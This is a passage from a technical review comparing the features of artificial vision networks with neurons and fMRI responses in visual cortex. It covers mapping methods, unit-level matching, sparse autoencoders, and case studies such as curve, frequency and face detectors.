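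Running the comparison in both directions gave the most practical result. The researchers compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, whose units lie on a simulated sheet and learn to respond like their neighbors. A linear map from the networks to human fMRI responses barely distinguished the two kinds. The reverse map distinguished them clearly and favored networks trained with moderate pressure for neighboring units to respond alike. Earlier evidence from the layout of visual cortex had favored the same networks. Adding a second direction can therefore distinguish models better than using a stricter map.

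### How each region relates to the others

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the brain-to-brain baseline to 47 image and video models. It compared the models with fMRI responses from 19 regions of visual cortex in ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. For most regions, the comparison could not separate several models from the best one. In V4, for example, a CLIP network and two versions of V-JEPA 2, a video model trained without labels, each explained 24 percent of the variance in the responses.

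With a linear map, the best models matched or beat the brain-to-brain baseline in almost all regions. This mostly shows how poorly one person's fMRI responses predict another's, though it sounds impressive next to a figure of 24 percent. The models did not saturate the baseline in this way under RSA. A model can pass the proposed test under one measure and fail it under another, so a claim that it has passed should name the measure.

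To distinguish between the tied models, Höfling and colleagues looked at how well each layer predicted every region, not just the one it was supposed to match. Suppose one person's V1 predicts another person's V1, V2 and V4 with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A layer in one model scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a layer in another scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The two layers predict V1 equally well, but the first layer's scores correlate almost perfectly with the human scores, while the second layer's correlate at −0.57 because it predicts V4 better than V1.

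These alignment patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between regions. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections more than expected by chance, with the connections estimated from scans of 1,065 other people. No model matched the human patterns as well as people matched one another. The models with the highest scores for a region often did not have the most humanlike pattern, and the V-JEPA models matched the human patterns poorly for most regions. Requiring a model to be among the best on both score and pattern left far fewer candidates for most regions.

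This test is another way to detect surplus content. A layer that predicts V1 and V4 equally well may contain everything V1 does plus much that belongs to later areas, and a fitted map to V1 would discard the extra. Höfling and colleagues accept that such a layer can be a good tool for predicting V1, but they do not count it as a good model of V1. This matters for interpretability because a researcher who assigned the layer to V1 would expect V1-like features in units that have little to do with V1. But the test can't identify those units, since it gives one pattern for the whole layer.

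### Untrained networks as a control

The simplest check on a comparison is to repeat it with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Such a network can still predict brain responses to some extent, because random filters respond to edges and contrast, later layers combine these responses over larger parts of the image, and regression gives more weight to the responses that help prediction. The untrained score shows how much of a match comes from the architecture and the fitting rather than from training. In the human fMRI data of Raugel and colleagues, the average correlation before training was a third of the final value.

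*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* shows that comparing the two scores is not enough. The study used fMRI responses in areas from V1 to V4, recorded from eight people who each saw the same 515 images several times. The researchers split the repeats of each image into two halves and predicted the responses in one half from those in the other. The response patterns that this prediction recovered consistently over many random splits formed a set of reproducible dimensions for each person and area. The first three dimensions accounted for 89 percent of the total weight.

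Next, the researchers predicted a person's responses from a network or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each dimension the predictions could express:

$$\text{coverage}_j = \|\mathbf{Q}^\top \mathbf{u}_j\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_j$ is a reproducible dimension, and the columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ span all the response patterns that the fitted map can produce. Coverage is 1 if the map can produce the dimension fully and 0 if it can't produce any of it. If the map could produce patterns only along a line 30 degrees away from the dimension, coverage would be $\cos^2 30° = 0.75$. The recovery profile is the list of these values, ordered from the most reproducible dimension to the least.

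Other people's brains covered the leading dimension almost completely, with an average of 0.96, and the top ten with a weighted average of 0.87. Across the 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks, accuracy differed by only 0.002 on average, but the trained networks' coverage was higher by an average of 0.15. Among pairs of human brains with similar accuracy, 90 percent differed in coverage by less than 0.035. In two of the network pairs, the untrained network's coverage was higher by more than 0.035.

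Coverage measures which dimensions a prediction can express, not how accurately it predicts each one. A trained network may therefore reach more dimensions but predict some of them badly, which would help explain why its overall accuracy was no higher. The researchers don't interpret the dimensions, because the individual directions can shift between equally good fits. They also tested only areas up to V4, although training makes a bigger difference to predictions of macaque IT than of V1.

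The score and recovery profile of an untrained copy are both useful for testing a claim about learned features in these early and middle areas. If the copy matches the trained network on both, the comparison gives no reason to credit training for the trained network's similarity to the cortex, even if that network contains features that look like those known from the cortex.

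## Whether single units and learned features match single neurons

A researcher who thinks a model unit detects dog heads might look in the cortex for neurons that also respond to dog heads. According to premise 2, a layer that shares a representation with the cortex also shares its features, so the search should succeed. A high prediction score does not show that the features are shared, because the map used to compute the score can combine many units to predict each neuron's response.

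### Same geometry, different axes

Suppose a layer has two units whose activations, $u$ and $v$, are uncorrelated across images and vary equally. A second layer has the units

$$p = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If each image is a point on a graph with axes $u$ and $v$, the second layer describes the same points with axes turned by 45 degrees. A linear map from the second layer predicts the first perfectly, since $u = (p-q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$. Linear CKA and RSA based on straight-line distances also give perfect scores, because turning the axes does not move the points. But $u$ and $p$ correlate at only $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and no other pairing of units does better. If $u$ responds to curves and $v$ to faces, each unit in the second layer combines the two responses, so none is specific to curves or to faces.

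The effect is larger in bigger layers. A random rotation of 100 uncorrelated units makes each new unit a weighted sum of all 100 old ones. The largest weight is typically around 0.25, so the best correlation between a new unit and any single old one falls to about 0.25, while linear prediction from all the old units stays perfect.

A measure that can detect the difference has to compare units one at a time. For two networks of equal size, researchers can pair each unit with one unit in the other network, choose the pairing with the highest average correlation, and report that average. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended this to systems of different sizes:

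$$\text{score} = \max_{P} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation, across images, between unit $i$ in one system and unit or neuron $j$ in the other, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight given to that pair. The weights cannot be negative, and they must add up to $1/N_a$ for each of the $N_a$ units in the first system and $1/N_b$ for each of the $N_b$ units in the second. A unit can therefore divide its weight among several partners, but every unit counts equally in the total.

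This last condition keeps large layers from looking similar to everything. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a third network that contains copies of all six units. Pairing each unit in a small network with its most similar unit in the large one gives both small networks a perfect match, which wrongly suggests that they match each other. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 against the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

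Rotating one network's axes tests whether separately trained networks converge on the same axes or only on the same geometry. The rotation will lower this score if the networks share axes, because their units will then have similar responses, but it will make no difference if they share only geometry, because the axes are then arbitrary.

### Rotating networks away from their own axes

Khosla and Williams tested the two hypotheses on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They rotated one network's activations in small steps, from its own axes to random ones, and calculated the soft-matching score with a second network at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, so the axes of these networks are not arbitrary. The score fell this way in early and late layers, and whether the two networks differed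 in random starting weights, architecture or training images.

A score that falls under rotation shows that the units match better than chance, but the match can still be poor. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, compared pairs of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of the cases Khosla and Williams had used. The best one-to-one match was far below the perfect score of 1, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it. At most widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, possibly because untrained units mostly follow a few simple properties, such as brightness, so many pairs correlate.

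Brown and colleagues also found that a network's performance depends on its axes. They rotated a layer of a trained network just before its threshold step, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and accuracy dropped substantially. When they rotated one layer after another in this way, the network performed about as badly as one whose early layers had never been trained. So most axes work badly for a given network, but separately trained networks can learn different axes that work well. Two networks with the same frozen early layers matched much better in their later layers, which suggests that some of the disagreement between networks starts in the early layers and carries into later ones.

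### Comparing the axes with cortex

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the question to brains. Their method matches each unit or recording site in one system to the best-correlated unit in another on one set of images, tests the match on other images, and repeats both steps after a rotation. They report that axes were consistent across individuals, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. This consistency is the most direct support for premise 2, because a shared geometry with arbitrary axes would not produce it.

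Networks can share axes with the human brain more than chance would predict and still agree with it much less than people's brains agree with one another. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* measured how regions selective for faces, bodies and places responded to 515 photographs in eight people. After correction for noise, the typical correlation between one person's region and another's was 0.98 for faces, 0.99 for bodies and 1.01 for places (the correction can push values slightly above 1). The study concludes that category-selective units in networks have a different kind of selectivity.

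One-to-one matching can also distinguish between hypotheses that linear prediction cannot. Khosla and Williams compared four networks trained only to recognize objects with human fMRI responses in three high-level visual pathways: the ventral stream, the dorsal stream, and a lateral stream that researchers associate with motion and social perception. Linear prediction ranked the networks in much the same order in every pathway. Soft-matching scores were higher in the ventral stream, as one would expect given the networks' training, and within that stream they were higher for convolutional networks than for transformers.

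Both of these human studies used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs, as did all the human experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and sparse components described below. They all share a small group of participants. None of them measured single neurons, so a match between a unit and a voxel reveals little about individual cells.

### Why single-neuron axes might be meaningful

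If any rotation of a layer carries the same information, something other than information must favor some axes over others. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that two facts about neurons are often enough to explain this preference: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy.

The two layers above illustrate their argument. Suppose $u$ and $v$ vary independently between −1 and 1. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so neurons that encode $u$ and $v$ separately each need a baseline of 1, and their combined average rate is 2. The mixtures $p$ and $q$ range from $-\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{2}$, so their neurons each need a baseline of about 1.41, and the combined average rate is 2.83. The rotated code needs 41 percent more firing to carry the same information, so a brain that saves energy should give each neuron one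 variable.

The result depends on which combinations of $u$ and $v$ occur. Here, both can be extreme at once, so the possible points fill a square, and rotating the axes makes the corners stick out. If the points filled a circle, every pair of axes would need the same baseline, and the penalty on firing would not favor any pair. Whittington and Dorrell therefore expect neurons to separate variables only when the variables' joint distribution is square enough. Their evidence comes mostly from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they say vision needs much more work because researchers do not know its algorithm or often even the task it solves.

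They also use an artificial example to argue that single units can reveal an algorithm. A small network has to sort four points into two classes. The points differ in three dimensions, and the third separates the classes by an adjustable gap. When the gap is large, the network uses the third dimension directly and needs two hidden units, but when it is small, the network gives each point its own unit. The responses of single units show which solution the network has learned. Matching units could therefore be some evidence for premise 3, which concerns shared computation, if researchers know which responses each algorithm would produce.

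Artificial networks can favor certain axes for a similar reason. The usual threshold rule acts on each unit separately, so rotating the inputs to a row of thresholds does not simply rotate the outputs. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows that when two networks are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task, a linear match between them guarantees that their preferred axes also match. If this applied to vision networks and the cortex, a high linear score would be evidence for premise 2 after all. But most trained networks have more units than they need, so they are not minimal, and it is unclear whether the cortex is. The imperfect matches between Brown and colleagues' wide networks suggest that the guarantee does not hold for networks trained in the ordinary way.

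*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* argues against the familiar explanation that brains have axes for faces, places and food because those categories matter to people. Networks given no information about which categories matter to people also develop units selective for particular categories.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) rotated the axes of 12 language models. The average match between one reference model and the others fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell for every pair. The match to human fMRI responses to sentences fell by 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in another. The models' own axes are therefore not arbitrary, but the best possible rotation gave much higher scores. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of vision networks and human sensory cortex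 come much closer to the best possible rotation. They also point out that units can recur across models even if each one responds to several unrelated things.

### How superposition hides agreement

Like rotation, superposition can leave two systems with the same features but different units, because each can pack those features into its units differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers one-to-one scores.

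Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be uncorrelated features with a variance of 1. One network has a unit that responds only to $f_1$. The other has a unit that mixes $n$ features equally:

$$b = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps the variance of $b$ at 1. Only $f_1$ appears in both units, so their correlation is its weight in $b$:

$$\operatorname{corr}(f_1, b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

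For three features this gives 0.58, and for ten features 0.32, even though the second network represents $f_1$ in full.

Two networks' units can also match poorly when both networks mix their features. If one pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, their best-matching units share one feature out of two and correlate at 0.5. Longon and colleagues prove that the correlation rises to 1 if a method recovers the original features exactly from both networks. Exact recovery requires that few features occur at once and that the mixing can be undone.

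Superposition can also lower linear scores. In the earlier example, two units store three features at 120 degrees to each other. If a neuron responds only to the third feature, a linear map from the two units can predict its response with a correlation of at most 0.82, because no weighted sum of the units can separate three independent features. An SAE can do better if the features seldom occur together, because it applies a threshold.

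Longon and colleagues first tested the idea on toy networks that had to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Each feature was present in a tenth of the examples. Pairs of networks with different starting weights learned many of the same features but combined them differently. The researchers then trained an SAE on each network and matched the SAE entries instead of the units. They did the same with pairs of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet, then used SAE entries to predict human fMRI responses in the high-level ventral stream.

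| Comparison | Measure | Effect of replacing units with SAE entries |
|---|---|---|
| Toy networks with 16 or 32 units | soft matching | large rise |
| Toy networks with 8 units | soft matching | fall |
| ResNet-50, middle layer | soft matching | fall |
| ResNet-50, deep layer | soft matching | rise |
| ViT-B/16, middle and deep layers | soft matching | rise, larger in the deep layer |
| SAE entries predict another network's units | linear regression | rise in most cases |
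| SAE entries predict another network's SAE entries | linear regression | fall, except in toy networks with 32 units |
| SAE entries predict human fMRI | linear regression | rise of 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16 |

The toy networks with 32 units learned nearly all 64 features, and their score came close to 1. The networks with 8 units shared few features, so there was less hidden agreement to find. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer of ResNet-50 may have little superposition because its features are simpler and more common, so the SAE's errors would outweigh the benefit of untangling them. Using SAEs on both sides of a regression adds two sets of errors, while the regression can already recombine features on the side it predicts.

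The toy experiment is strong evidence that superposition can hide agreement, because the researchers knew the true features. The fMRI result is weaker evidence, partly because an SAE's threshold makes the path from units to voxels nonlinear. Anand and colleagues had shown that a nonlinear map raises ResNet-50's score on macaque recordings without changing the network. In the toy networks, the researchers used SAEs with random weights to check whether extra entries and sparsity alone would raise the score. But they acknowledge that in real networks a trained SAE might build useful new features instead of recovering ones the network already had. The gain for the transformer was also small, although the pattern was similar in all four people tested.

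### SAE features and sparse components in human data

Longon and colleagues used all the SAE entries together to predict each voxel. This shows that the dictionary is useful, but not that any single entry has a counterpart in the brain. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested entries individually in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*. They trained SAEs on every layer of six vision networks, with 16 times as many entries as the layer had dimensions, and looked for the single entry that best tracked each voxel's response in eight people.

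The best match between an entry and a voxel scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average over voxels was 0.24. Fitted models that combined many features averaged 0.34. One well-chosen entry therefore comes surprisingly close to a fitted model in predicting a voxel, though both averages are low, partly because fMRI is noisy. In a version of CLIP, the entries that best matched regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded to images of those things.

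These results make it plausible that some SAE entries respond to the same categories as patches of human cortex, but they do not show that SAE entries match cortex better than ordinary units would. Mao and colleagues also chose each entry from a very large set, so the highest scores are weak evidence of how well a typical entry matches.

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, simplified the brain data as well, by breaking four people's fMRI responses into 20 components per pathway. They required each component's responses and voxel weights to be non-negative. The most consistent components in the ventral stream responded to scenes, faces, bodies, food and text, although the researchers had not specified these categories in advance. They applied the same method to several networks.

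To compare the network with the brain, they recorded how often each pair of images had the same strongest component in each, then correlated the results. With this measure, a trained AlexNet scored 0.19 for the ventral stream, 0.05 for the lateral stream and 0.06 for the dorsal stream. Linear prediction had given 0.18, 0.18 and 0.23. AlexNet therefore matched the ventral stream better than the other two on the new measure, but not with linear prediction.

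When Marvi and colleagues paired the components one to one, however, they found only a modest match in every pathway. The network and the ventral stream tend to group the same images together, but the responses of their individual components are much less alike. The researchers looked at the images that drove the network's components and judged that visual similarity mattered most. A network component and a brain component could both respond strongly to many faces but differ in which other images drive them almost as strongly.

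### What a match means for an SAE feature

A match with brain data is independent evidence for an SAE feature because the SAE was not trained on that data. If a feature that appears to represent food also predicts how a food-selective patch of human cortex responds to new images, the feature is less likely to be an artifact of one dictionary. The evidence is stronger if the feature predicts those responses better than both the best ordinary unit and the best feature from an SAE with random weights, since a large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance. Even then, the match does not show that the network uses the feature to produce its output.

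A failed match is harder to interpret. The SAE may have split one feature over several entries or merged several into one, which the researcher can check by training other SAEs with different sizes and starting weights. The neuron may also mix features, and if it combines four equally, a perfect SAE entry for one of them will correlate with it at only 0.5. Researchers could try to separate the mixed features by training an SAE on the neural data, but Longon and colleagues consider this impractical with the amount of fMRI data available, and they note that it is uncertain whether brains use superposition.

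A match can also be hidden when a neuron's responses and an SAE entry's values are distributed differently. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in macaque V4 respond in a graded way along a line between the images that excite them most and those that excite them least. An SAE entry is zero for most images and positive for a few. If a neuron's responses follow a bell curve, and an SAE entry tracks exactly the same property but is active only for the top 5 percent of images, the two will correlate at only about 0.4. A second entry for the opposite end of the line would recover more of the neuron's range, so researchers should test pairs of opposite entries before rejecting either one.

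Finally, the electrodes may have missed the right neurons, or a voxel may have averaged their responses with those of other neurons. A failed match is evidence that the cortex lacks a feature only to the extent that researchers have made these other explanations unlikely.

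## Curve, frequency and face detectors in networks and in cortex

The strongest support neuroscience could give an account of a network's features would come from different researchers independently finding the same specific feature in the network and in the brain. Such a match would identify what the two systems share, which a correlation over thousands of units does not. Detectors for curves, changes in spatial frequency and faces are three candidates.

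### Curve detectors

InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, contains units that respond to curved lines. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls them probably the best-characterized units in the network. Cammarata and colleagues had tested them with artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and some orientations between those ranges produced no strong response in any unit.

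Gorton trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers. In the layer with the curve units, some SAE entries closely matched the known units, while others responded to curves at orientations missing from those units. The network represented these curves only in combinations of units. A researcher looking for a unit to match a cortical neuron tuned to one of those orientations would have found none and might have concluded that the network lacked the feature.

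One unit had puzzled earlier researchers because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE decomposed it mainly into three entries, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third entry was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve entry fell, while the maximum activations of the single-curve entries rose. This supports the idea that the unit stores two separate features, although the result depends on the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report that presents examples without a systematic test.

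Physiologists had found neurons tuned to curvature in macaque V4 long before anyone studied InceptionV1. Pasupathy and colleagues showed macaques 366 closed shapes made of convex and concave parts and recorded from 109 V4 neurons. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain position relative to the shape's center, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2021), in *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells*, reanalyzed these recordings and emphasized that V4 neurons distinguish between an arc that forms the edge of a bulge and the same arc when it forms the edge of a dent. The label "curve detector" leaves out this distinction. Gorton's artificial curves varied in orientation and radius, which does not test whether the network's curve detectors make it. The units and the neurons could therefore respond to different properties despite sharing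 a label.

Mehrani and Tsotsos also found that a single curved part is too simple a description of what most of these neurons respond to. They built a model that separates bulges from dents, fitted it to each neuron's responses to 60 percent of the shapes and tested it on the rest. For a typical neuron, about half of the possible parts contributed to the fitted response, some raising it and others lowering it. The median correlation on the test shapes was 0.60. An older model that does not separate bulges from dents reached 0.57 in a slightly different test, so the overall scores are only slight evidence for the more detailed account.

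The same paper compares the V4 recordings with 100 randomly chosen units from AlexNet. These units fitted the recordings worse than three of the five models designed for V4. A random sample could easily have missed the best matches, but the result does not suggest that V4's kind of curvature tuning is common among AlexNet's units.

The match between the V4 neurons and the InceptionV1 units suggests that curvature is useful to very different systems that process images. This is some support for universality, the recurrence of the same features in separately trained systems. The support is modest because curves are an obvious thing for a visual system to detect, and because researchers knew about the V4 neurons before they examined the network. The V4 recordings don't test whether Cammarata and colleagues labeled the InceptionV1 units correctly. The evidence for those labels comes from showing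 curves to the network, and it would be just as good if V4 had no curvature tuning.

### High-low frequency detectors

A less obvious feature would make a more convincing match. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that the researchers had not expected to find. Each unit responds when one side of its receptive field contains a high-frequency pattern and the other side a low-frequency one. Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image, so it is high in a patch of fur and low in a blurred background.

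To test this description, they optimized images to activate the units. All of these images showed the contrast in frequency, even when the procedure rewarded variety. The photographs that most strongly activated one of the units often showed a sharply focused object against a blurred background, although some showed a change in frequency within a single object. Tests with artificial patterns confirmed that each unit responds to a limited range of orientations and that the 15 units together cover the full circle.

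To examine how the network builds these units, the researchers also split the weights connecting them to earlier layers into two components. One responds to high-frequency patterns and the other to low-frequency patterns, mostly regardless of orientation. The high-frequency component excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the low-frequency component does the opposite. The analysis is approximate because it ignores the network's thresholds when it traces connections across several layers.

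The detectors mainly help the next layer find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 have similar detectors, all 29 to 33 percent of the way through the network.

Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported neurons with a similar property in mouse V1 in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They wanted to know how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response. They showed mice 5,100 photographs and recorded V1 with calcium imaging, which uses fluorescence to show when cells are active. Overnight they trained a digital twin of these neurons. For each neuron, they used the twin to make 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response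 to each at 85 percent or more of its maximum. The next day they showed the images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons.

On average, the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the neuron's best image, fairly close to the predicted 85 percent. Control images that were more similar to the best image, pixel by pixel, produced much weaker responses, so these neurons tolerate the particular kinds of change made in the varied images.

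The images revealed receptive fields with two parts, one where the neuron requires a fixed pattern and one where it responds to many different pieces of the same texture. To check this, Ding and colleagues made new images that combined a neuron's fixed pattern with random pieces of its texture. These produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images, while images with the texture filling the whole receptive field produced only 31 percent.

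For 77 percent of the neurons, the texture had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed pattern, and for about 5 percent it had a lower one. Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and the background with different striped patterns. The twin predicted that 99 percent of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in spatial frequency for 39 percent, only in orientation for 22 percent, and in both for 38 percent.

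Ding and colleagues write that these neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors in networks and suggest that both systems may use the feature to find boundaries. This match is stronger evidence of universality than the match for curves, because the feature is less obvious and the researchers searched for tolerated changes without assuming that it existed. Recordings from the neurons confirmed the two-part structure, but the preference for boundaries is less certain because it rests on the twin's predictions.

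The match is also incomplete. The network builds its detectors from two general components that respond to high or low frequency, but the mouse neurons also depend on specific patterns. When Ding and colleagues replaced a neuron's texture with one made for another neuron, the response fell to 74 percent. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55 percent.

The wiring evidence also differs. Researchers can trace the network weights that produce the contrast in frequency. In the mouse, Ding and colleagues used a dataset that combines recordings with a map of connections to analyze 19 neurons and the 570 neurons that receive signals from them. They measured tolerance to shifts in position on a scale from 0 (an ideal simple cell, which responds to stripes in one exact position) to 1 (an ideal complex cell, which tolerates shifts). Receiving neurons scored 0.16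 higher on average than sending neurons, compared with a difference of 0.14 among nearby pairs without a connection. This is consistent with tolerance building up from one neuron to the next, but it does not show how the cortex produces the contrast in frequency. The mouse study therefore supports premise 2 (shared features) more than premise 3 (shared computation).

Ding and colleagues did not test primates, but they call for a comparison with nonhuman primates, whose V1 differs from that of mice in important ways. They also note that people often perceive the higher-frequency side of a boundary as the object. This tendency makes a similar mechanism in primates plausible, but it does not show which neurons are involved or whether any resemble those in mice.

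### Face cells and the answer key

Face cells are neurons in macaque IT that respond more to faces than to other objects. Neuroscientists have studied them closely, but researchers still disagree about what they encode. This casts doubt on premise 4, that neuroscientists understand the cortex well enough to check networks against it, because face cells should be a favorable case.

One view is that face cells encode properties of faces. Chang and Tsao described about 50 dimensions along which faces vary. According to the summary in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, they found that each cell's response rises or falls roughly linearly as a face changes along the cell's preferred direction. On this view, a cell might encode the shape of a hairline or the distance between the eyes, and its weaker responses to other objects would matter little.

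Vinken and colleagues argued in 2023 that face cells encode general properties of objects, and that faces happen to have many of those properties. They showed macaques hundreds of non-face objects and found that a cell's responses to them predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Networks trained on general objects accounted for this relationship, while color and simple shape did not. On this view, the responses to other objects are part of what the cell encodes.

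The two views lead to different conclusions about the same network unit. Suppose a unit and a face cell both respond strongly to faces, but the unit also responds weakly to clocks and not to chairs, while the cell responds weakly to chairs and not to clocks. If face cells encode faces as such, the two could still be counterparts, and the researcher should compare their responses to different faces. If face cells encode general object properties, the mismatch on clocks and chairs is evidence that the unit and the cell respond to different things.

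Higgins and colleagues reported in 2021 that single face cells in macaques matched single variables in a network. The network learned to compress pictures of faces into a few variables and rebuild the pictures from them, and the training encouraged each variable to capture a separate property, such as age. The result is evidence that some learned axes line up with those of single neurons, but it cannot settle the dispute, because a network trained only on faces gives little basis for predicting how the cells respond to other objects, such as clocks and chairs.

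Both views may be partly right, because the macaque face cells that Shi and colleagues recorded switched from general object tuning to a different tuning for faces after roughly 100 milliseconds. Spike counts usually combine the periods before and after the switch, so a unit that matches them could correspond to the early tuning, the late tuning or a mixture of the two.

Human fMRI results show that the label "face-selective" is not enough to establish that a network unit responds like a brain region. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) searched 35 networks for units selective for categories such as faces, bodies and scenes, using the images that neuroscientists use to locate such regions in people. They found these units in every trained network and in no untrained one. They then compared the units' responses to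 515 other photographs with those of nine brain regions in eight people. The median correlation in overall response strength was 0.71 between people and 0.56 between networks and people. For the detailed pattern of responses within a region, the corresponding medians were 0.47 and 0.21.

The human face region responded about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' face units did not. The human scene region responded less when a scene contained people, and the networks did not reproduce this either. The researchers also tested the networks' category-selective units by removing them and by using them alone, and found them neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding brain regions.

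Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that neuroscientists can look up what a face cell encodes and compare that with what a unit encodes. The weaker claim that recorded responses can count against a proposed match still holds, even if nobody agrees on what the cell encodes. A network with a true counterpart to the cell should reproduce the cell's responses to many images, including images without faces.

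### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressive feature

Researchers usually start looking for a detector by finding the images that activate a unit or neuron most. For many macaque neurons, these images show only half of what the neuron is selective for. *Dual-feature selectivity* reports that many neurons in V1 and V4 fire steadily while the animal looks at a gray screen, and that one kind of image raises their firing above this baseline while another kind lowers it.

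The researchers used digital twins to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. They classed 315 of 443 V1 neurons and 168 of 205 V4 neurons as having graded responses rather than strong responses to only a few images. For nearly all of these neurons, the images with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another more than random images did, and so did the images with the highest. Suppression therefore had a consistent visual cause. For example, a V4 neuron might respond most to one arrangement of contours and least to a certain combination of colors.

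For the graded V4 neurons, an image's similarity to these two extremes explained an average of 23 percent of the variation in the twin's predictions, compared with 4 percent for similarity to random images. Replacing only one extreme also made the similarity-based predictions worse, so both extremes carried information. The images that excited one neuron often suppressed others, including neurons in the other monkey.

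*A Tale of Two Tails* reaches a similar conclusion through a more direct test. The study used a model to make images that should suppress neurons in macaque V4, then recorded the neurons' responses while macaques viewed them. The recordings confirmed that the neurons had anti-preferred stimuli, the paper's term for images that suppress them. The paper also finds that predicting a neuron's responses requires both its preferred and its anti-preferred images.

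Suppressive features complicate the search for counterparts between networks and cortex. A high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 also receives inhibition, and its weights are nearly symmetrical, so the image that suppresses it most should be roughly the mirror image of the one that excites it most. The macaque neurons show no such consistent relationship. Two neurons could both respond most to curves while one is suppressed by straight lines and the other by a particular texture, and calling both curve detectors would hide that difference. A unit with a threshold at zero has no negative activations, so researchers have to examine its input before the threshold to find what suppresses it.

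### Descriptions in words

Checking thousands of neurons against thousands of network features would take a very long time if people had to write every description by hand. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated the descriptions for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques, using twins from the same line of research. For each neuron, they used the twin to select the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and, if the neuron had graded responses, the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which handles both images and text, captioned each photograph in detail and then summarized what the captions had in common. The summary for one V4 neuron described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

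To test a description, the researchers had an image generator make new pictures from it. They tried each picture at different rotations, sizes and positions, because the descriptions identified a feature better than they specified where it should appear. The twin then predicted the neuron's response. As a control, they made the same adjustments to random photographs. The table shows how many neurons had at least one picture that passed the threshold.

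| Area and goal | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, response in the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, response in the bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, response in the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, response in the bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The large gap between the columns shows that the descriptions contain specific information about the twins. The test is less demanding than the percentages suggest, since the top 5 percent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, and a picture can pass without coming close to the response to the best 15. Lad and colleagues point this out and recommend a direct comparison.

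They also note that the method, without instructions about neuroscience, rediscovered the tuning of V1 neurons to oriented edges and spatial frequency. This is a useful check, although the instructions did ask Gemini to describe the orientation and size of the features. In V4, the descriptions mentioned combinations of curvature, texture and color, which physiologists had already found with other methods.

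### When a network supplies the answer key

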